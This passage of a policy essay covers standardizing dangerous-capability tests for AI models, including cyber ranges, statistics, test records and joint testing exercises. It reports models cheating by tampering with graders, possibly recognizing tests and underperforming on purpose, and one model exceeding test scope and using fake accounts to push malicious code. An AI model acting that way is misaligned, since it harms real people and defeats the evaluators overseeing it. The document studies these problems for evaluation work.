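| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The institute noted in April that its ranges may be easier than real networks, so these results don't show that the models could break into any company. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time.

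The newer version of Mythos Preview beat a range that no earlier model had passed. The ballots and comment periods for an ISO standard normally take at least 32 weeks, not counting drafting. New models could therefore beat a range before the committee standardizing it held its final vote.

A test that has become too easy for AI models hides their further progress. In the simple statistical model from NIST's AI 800-3 report, a gain of 2 units in ability can raise an AI model's success rate from 50% to 88%. If the AI model's ability is already 3 units above the task's difficulty, the same gain raises the rate only from 95% to 99%. A tester who gives each AI model ten attempts would probably miss this smaller increase.

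Other evaluators have also seen models reach the top score on their tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra averaged 100% on the company's individual challenges both in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's earlier model had scored 94% and 85%, respectively. However, Astra scored only 52% on evasion and did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so those tests could still measure further improvement.

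When an outside tester runs short of hard tasks, it depends more on the developer it is supposed to be checking. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed the next version in September, its main evidence included 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic.

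The best reply is to standardize how testers build and describe a range, so that they can replace the range itself as often as necessary. They can also get more information from each range by counting the steps a model completes, as the institute did when Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next-best model averaged 16. Once every model finishes, testers can compare costs instead. If they also run a few of the same models on the old and new ranges, they can estimate how much harder the new one is. Thermometrists similarly kept their old fixed points while measuring corrections to them.

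### Models that cheat or recognize a test

An AI agent can pass a test without having the ability the tester wants to measure, for example by finding the answer online or tampering with the grading program. NIST's testing centre has published a research post on cheating in agent evaluations.

If some models cheat more than others, their scores are hard to compare. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks honestly. Another can solve only 40%, but it cheats in a third of its runs and always gets away with it. Its score is also 60%:

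1/3 + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.6

Testers can find some cheating by reading records of what the model did, and they can report results with and without the runs where it cheated. They shouldn't always discard those runs. In a cybersecurity test, a model that breaks into the grading program has shown a capability the tester should know about, even though it didn't solve the task.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according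 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested. Better scores alone can't settle the disagreement, because either could produce them.

The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer, but results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

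Doctors face a similar problem with the white-coat effect, in which a patient's blood pressure rises at the clinic, and they handle it by having patients take readings at home. AI testers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use, but few users ask for anything that would show whether a model could help make a weapon. In capability tests, it matters whether a model recognizes the test mainly if it then deliberately does worse than it could. Testers can look for this by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. But this isn't guaranteed to work, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

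### Developers' interests and outside reviews

Developers write and run many of the tests themselves, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards. METR's reviews of Anthropic's work show how much outside checks reduce this conflict of interest.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Information from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit |
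| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker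 than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its November study, but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors could use details of how a company speeds up its research. But METR's readers can't check the redacted evidence for mistakes in the way that the kilogram laboratories could check each other's lists of uncertainties. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

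SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this arrangement is not a safeguard, because METR has too few staff, its members are too close to people at the AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

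Still, these ties have not made METR uncritical of Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't make Anthropic act on it. METR's right to disclose whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence partly remedies this. A common reporting standard could require every outside reviewer to make the same disclosure.

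### The antitrust suit

Developers who want to agree on tests also have to consider competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

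The suit is about the pace of development, not about how to name or run a test. American courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its benefits. With a joint technical standard, they generally weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The legal risk therefore depends on what the developers agree on. Using the term "novice uplift study" for the same kind of trial doesn't reduce anyone's output, but a joint promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain score is much closer to what the subscribers allege. Even a weak lawsuit could discourage harmless cooperation, because companies' lawyers may tell staff to avoid meetings with rivals.

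Developers can reduce this risk by working through a third party. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), one evaluator, METR, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using a third party isn't a complete defence, since competitors can also coordinate illegally through one. Official guidance on which kinds of agreement are lawful would help more. Governments could also set the thresholds themselves, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on them.

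### American, Chinese and European aims

The American centre has to promote national interests as well as good measurement. According to NIST, the centre's work includes seeking "dominance" of international standards, assessing rival countries' AI systems and looking for hidden backdoors in them. It has already assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Abdu and Jacobs note that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for using international standards bodies to promote "American values" and to "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese officials would have good reason to be wary of a test tied to those aims.

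American groups have similar suspicions about China. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, describes benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers", in a passage that Abdu and Jacobs quote. It warns that China is trying to dominate standard-setting and that a Chinese-led system of benchmarks could put American firms at a disadvantage. The foundation has an interest in describing China's aims this way, since it wants governments to take benchmarks seriously. But its warning shows that both countries could treat the choice of a test as a contest.

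The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use standardized protocols, so an agreed test would make the law easier to enforce. The American centre, by contrast, has the task of opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The two sides could accept a test method on technical grounds and still disagree over it if European regulators used it to restrict American models.

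They don't have to settle that dispute to agree on a method. American and European cardiologists use the same protocol to check blood pressure monitors, even though they disagree about who has hypertension. The United States and the European Union already share guidance through the International Network. China isn't a member of the network but has a vote in ISO, so a global vocabulary would be easier to negotiate through ISO. Urgent technical guidance would be easier to negotiate through the network because it is smaller.

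### Whether AI tests borrow authority from standards

Even if governments and developers dealt with all these problems, Abdu and Jacobs would still question whether the resulting tests deserved the authority of standards. In their account, standards earn trust partly through technical expertise and partly through procedures that let affected groups take part. AI developers often skip these procedures, but the language of standards makes their evaluations appear neutral, expert and suitable for everyone.

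Abdu and Jacobs think this also shifts power. If an evaluation can stand in for a standard, a company that writes evaluations of child safety or election misinformation begins to look like an authority on those subjects. They also criticize Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he said that the science of testing AI was far less developed than the science of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for more money for measurement. They think this comparison puts industry's technical experts at the centre of AI policy and gives lawmakers a reason to wait.

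Without agreed tests, developers can choose the results that make their models look safe. Suppose four reasonable tests each have an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A developer that ran all four on such a model would get at least one reassuring result 59% of the time and could publish only that one. Choosing the test in advance, with outsiders involved, would prevent this.

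Their remedy is less convincing. They want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, but useful standards have often come after them. Regnault compared thermometers before anyone had a satisfactory definition of temperature, and testers ran face recognition trials for about a decade before ISO and IEC published their standard. Choi describes how the American government wrote advice on software testing without an accepted practice to draw on, and the advice had little effect. Early AI tests are necessary for working out what a standard should contain, but it is a mistake to treat them as settled.

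Amodei's claim that testing is immature is also compatible with Abdu and Jacobs' own complaint that evaluations lack rigour. If they are right, lawmakers should be cautious about writing today's tests into law. That isn't a reason to delay all regulation, because lawmakers could still require outside access or the reporting of results.

Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that companies have used formal standards for marketing too, and that industry often has too much influence over committees. They don't think that making evaluations more like standards would solve the political problems. The Office Open XML ballots support this view, because a proposal can satisfy every voting rule without settling the original dispute. Abdu and Jacobs's essay focuses on how companies and officials talk about evaluations, so it offers little direct evidence that such talk has led officials to make worse decisions.

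Their argument matters most for the list of harms and the acceptance thresholds. Statisticians can work out how many attempts a cyber test needs without consulting the public, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra help with a biological weapon is tolerable, or whether a model's benefits justify the risk. Developers make that judgment for company thresholds, and a few officials make it for the classified American threshold. The people who would be harmed by a wrong decision have little say in either.

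## How a shared taxonomy could be built, step by step

Rival organizations find it easier to agree on how to describe a test than on which test to use or which result counts as too dangerous. A plausible plan for building a taxonomy of dangerous-capability tests would therefore start with descriptions and leave thresholds until last.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who could do it | Where it could break |
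|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Existing glossaries and published tests | A numbered list of terms | NIST or the International Network, later ISO | Organizations keep their old meanings |
| Test record | The terms, plus examples of each kind of test | A form with fixed fields | The Network, with developers and outside testers | Testers leave awkward fields vague |
| Joint comparisons | One model, shared tasks, completed records | The size and causes of differences between testers | Government institutes and independent testers | All the testers share a mistake |
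| Sealed tests | Secret tasks and secure access to models | Comparable scores | A trusted body with secure facilities | Outsiders can't find errors |
| Thresholds | Scores, baselines and a judgment about harm | A rule for when to act | Regulators and developers | Developers choose settings that keep scores low |

The steps can overlap. Testers can compare results on one model before they finish a glossary, and the comparison may show which terms they have been using differently.

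### Common terms

Existing glossaries conflict in small ways. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network's guidance from July, uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST's draft on benchmarks calls performance optimization. It uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Someone who reports running one evaluation may therefore have run one set of tasks or many. A committee could choose one term for each concept and list the synonyms beside it, so that nobody has to rewrite old reports. Agreeing on words such as "critical" would take longer, because developers have built them into their own policies.

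NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems is the closest precedent. By the end of 2020, NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, was reviewing comments on an early draft. NIST took comments on a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), from March to September 2023. A later edition with the same title (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the technology company Cisco and the British institute.

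That edition gives each attack a number. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, is NISTAML.018. It appears under four headings, because an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its output, steal information or misuse the model. The numbering isn't perfectly consistent. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has a different number under each of three headings. But citing a number still leaves less room for misunderstanding than citing only a name.

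The 2025 edition covered the security of AI agents in less than a page, but NIST's November 2026 draft focuses on agents. NIST could make this change because it had never presented the list as complete.

The taxonomy has lasted and attracted outside authors, which suggests that specialists find it useful. Direct evidence of its use is weaker. The OECD's policy database has had an entry for it, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), since May, but that shows only that an official thought it worth recording.

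The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also had an easier subject than dangerous capabilities. Researchers had already published and named many of the attacks, and they can name an attack without measuring how much damage it does. Listing an attack doesn't force a developer to delay a release. Vassilev and colleagues didn't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because they said it depends on the use. A taxonomy of capability tests could copy the numbering and the regular revisions, and could likewise make no recommendation on acceptable risk, but it would also have to describe the attacker and the effort behind each result.

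### A record for any test

The International Network agrees that report templates help others to repeat a test. But participants at its San Diego meeting could not agree on how flexible the templates should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A form designed for cyber tests would work poorly for an uplift study, but if testers can change any field, readers can't compare the results. One compromise is a short set of required fields, with extra pages for each type of test.

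This is how a tester might fill in the core for an invented cyber test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a small company's network and copying a protected file, without human help |
| Actor assumed | A criminal with basic programming skills who has stolen one employee's password |
| Model | Exact version and provider; filters for dangerous requests switched off |
| Tools | Command line, Python and common scanning software; no internet access |
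| Budget | 10 attempts at each of 50 simulated networks, with 5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt |
| Grader | A program checks for a secret code in the file; staff read 50 transcripts to look for cheating |
| Baseline | Programming students with internet access but no AI succeeded in 5% of attempts, given one working day each |
| Result | 40% of attempts succeeded |
| Uncertainty | ±4 percentage points for these 50 networks; up to ±14 for similar networks |
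| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or sooner if a model passes 90% or the networks leak |

The expiry date is needed because models become too capable for existing tests. After that date, the result would still describe the old model, but testers would have to test the next model on new networks. Testers are most likely to leave the actor and baseline fields vague, because the first requires a theory of who would do the harm and the second requires a trial with real people. An entry of "not measured" would be acceptable, because readers would at least know that the comparison is missing.

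The 50 networks should not include any that the tester used to improve the prompts. NAAIMES calls using the same tasks for tuning and scoring one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If the tester had only 50 networks, that would leave 10 to 15 for the score, too few to measure a success rate precisely.

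### Three testers, one model

Suppose testers A, B and C all run this test on the same version of a model. The record above is A's.

| Tester | Tokens per attempt | Prompts | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | Basic | 40% |
| B | 5 million | Basic | 43% |
| C | 20 million | Tuned on separate practice networks | 58% |

They would first ask whether chance could explain the differences. Each made 500 attempts, so the standard error of A's result is at most:

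√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The other two standard errors are almost the same. For the difference between two testers, the 95% range is therefore:

1.96 × √(2.2² + 2.2²) = about 6 points either way

Chance could easily explain the 3-point gap between A and B, but not the 18-point gap between A and C. This calculation works because all three used the same networks. If each had built its own 50 networks, the range could have been as wide as 19 points either way, and even the larger gap might have come from the choice of networks.

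Ruling out chance doesn't prove that C's better elicitation caused the gap. C's grader might be more lenient, or A's software might have a fault. The testers can find the cause by exchanging parts of the test.

| Check | If elicitation caused the gap | If something else did |
|---|---|---|
| A reruns the test with C's prompts and budget | A's score rises to about 58% | It stays near 40%, so they look for a software fault or a different model version |
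| A's grader marks C's attempts | C's score hardly changes | It falls towards 40%, so the graders differ |
| Both testers try new networks | C stays well ahead | The gap closes, so C's settings suited only the old networks |

If elicitation did cause the gap, the testers should report all three scores with their settings, because the average, 47%, describes none of the three set-ups.

### What real testers found

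The International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), had a similar experience in its first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The institutes shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of picking out the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the combined margin of error they reported, so a small difference in method may have remained.

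A reading test produced a wider gap, for a different reason.

| Tester | Worked examples given to the model | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The scores differed because the Americans had spent more time improving the prompts, which the others had chosen not to do, rather than because anyone had made a mistake. The institutes therefore discussed reporting a range of scores for different levels of effort instead of trying to agree on a single score. Both tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to work together.

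Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). A third, on AI agents, followed in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two strands of this third exercise.

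In the strand on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the tests, and institutes from several countries translated tasks and graded the results in their own languages. Two AI models also graded the results. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Recording only "graded by AI" would hide a large source of error.

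In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, then split the work of varying one setting at a time, so this strand compared settings more than testers. The choice of puzzles affected the results most, with one model solving about 68% of one set and 11% of the other. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, though Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models might make better use of more tokens.

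They also found faults in the test. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Technical problems of some kind appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though a better agent might have worked around them. Three testers using that puzzle could have agreed closely on a score that was too low. In joint comparisons, people therefore need to read transcripts and, if possible, use a second set of tasks from a different source.

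The report itself contains a mix-up that a fixed record might have prevented. In its analysis, one model, E, got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other, F, did not. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, so anyone who relied on it would adjust the wrong one.

On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint result, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier.

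| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |
| Average progress through its 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

With ten attempts each, chance would produce a gap as wide as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time. The other two measures make the conclusion much more certain. The assessment also states the token limit, whether safeguards were on, and how the simulated network differs from a real one, so it includes most of the information in the invented record. It doesn't specify the attacker's skill or give an expiry date. Because the two institutes published one set of figures, readers can't tell whether each would have reached the same result on its own.

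### Sealed tests and thresholds

Once testers know which settings affect the results, a trusted body could run secret tasks under fixed conditions, as NIST does for face recognition, and publish the completed records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute similarly wants testers to be as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks.

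The body running a sealed test could catch errors like the wrong file name by letting a second tester with security clearance inspect the tasks, and by publishing harmless tasks after they expire. Critics would then find some mistakes they would otherwise miss, though they would find them late.

Regulators and developers would set the thresholds and would have to tie each one to a record. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 50% of attempts. The model in the example exceeds that limit with C's settings but not with A's, so a developer could avoid the rule by testing with less effort. A rule that specified a 20-million-token budget and tuned prompts would be harder to avoid, but the regulator would still have to revise it when testers found better methods.

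Countries don't all have to use the same threshold. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that safety thresholds suit a small group of like-minded governments, which can respond quickly and have the expertise but lack broad legitimacy. Governments with different thresholds could still read the same test record.

### Who could lead

| Leader | Speed | Legitimacy | Access to models | Independence |
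|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Fast | Good at home, weaker abroad | Depends on voluntary agreements | From developers, but not from national policy |
| ISO and IEC | Slow | Broadest | None, since committees write documents and don't run tests | Mixed, because company experts help write drafts |
| Industry consortium | Fast | Weak among outsiders | Best | Weakest |
| Regulator | Slow until it has legal powers | Strong where its law applies | Can compel it, if the law allows | From developers, but exposed to politics |

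The American centre shows an agency's strengths and weaknesses. It can publish a joint assessment within a week of a model's release, but NIST says the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network. The EU's AI Office ran some of the cyber tests in the third exercise, which shows that a regulator can do technical work too.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the roles of the Network's ten members in its three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading answers to designing tasks on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. The AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test doesn't give a member authority over it, and that independent testers also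 need control over methods, publication and the resources to repeat the work. If the same few institutes always control the models and the computers, other countries may see the taxonomy as belonging to those institutes.

No single leader does well in every column, so it is probably most practical to split the work. The Network could draft the terms and the record, and its members could take turns running the comparisons. After testers had used the terms for a year or two, the Network could submit them to ISO, where China and other non-members would have a vote. A consortium could arrange access to models, and regulators could require developers to publish completed records without prescribing the tests.

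### Too early or too late

The case against early standardization is that a committee may lock in the wrong categories or tests. Standardizing the 2025 attack taxonomy as a complete list, for example, would have left agents almost entirely out. An official test would also give developers a reason to train models to pass it, and officials might treat a pass as proof of safety. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that NIST's Jesse Dunietz said at a conference in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate earlier, predictive AI systems. A committee still working out how to evaluate those systems is unlikely to choose the right permanent test for agents.

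Waiting also causes problems, some of them irreversible. If a tester doesn't record the token limit or the exact model version, nobody may be able to recover that information after the developer withdraws the model. Organizations also build up years of results in their own formats, which makes switching harder, as it did for companies with old function-point records. Meanwhile, developers and governments still have to decide whether to release models. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardization between the British and American institutes, so some of the demand for common standards comes from the companies being tested.

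The argument for waiting is strong for tasks and thresholds, because a regulator who writes a flawed test into law may be stuck with it for years. It is weak for terms and records, because a flawed form does little harm to the tester who fills it in, and the Network can add a field in the next version. Testers could therefore start using a record now, with a version number and a yearly review.

### How to tell whether it worked

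Publishing a taxonomy would not show that it had helped anyone. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes a standards body's outputs, which are documents, from what happens after they are published. The main outcome is adoption, which evaluators could estimate from downloads, citations, surveys and checks of whether published work follows the standard. The final goals, such as safer systems or faster innovation, come later and are harder to attribute to one document.

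Lane's central requirement is a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose 40% of developers' test reports state the token budget before the record comes out. A year later the figure is 80% among developers who adopted the record and 65% among those who didn't, perhaps because customers had started asking for it. The record would then account for about 15 points of the 40-point rise:

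(80 − 40) − (65 − 40) = 15

Even that could overstate the standard's benefit, because careful developers are more likely to adopt a standard and might have improved faster without it. Lane recommends collecting data before the standard appears and using independent evaluators. If few developers adopt it, the evaluators should find out why. Better publicity would help if developers had not heard of the record, but not if the record didn't suit their tests.

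The approach is well established in fields such as development economics, but Lane acknowledges that nobody has applied it to standards, for AI or anything else. There are only about a dozen leading developers, which may be too few cases for a clear answer. Long-term effects could also take too long to measure. In agricultural research, returns most often took 11 to 20 years to appear.

Joint exercises offer a quicker check. The Network could give the record to a randomly chosen half of the testers and see whether their first scores, before any debugging, were closer together than the other half's. The initial gaps of 6.5 and 9.4 points in the 2024 exercise roughly indicate the room for improvement. Ten members would make two very small groups, so the Network would need to include outside testers or repeat the exercise several times.
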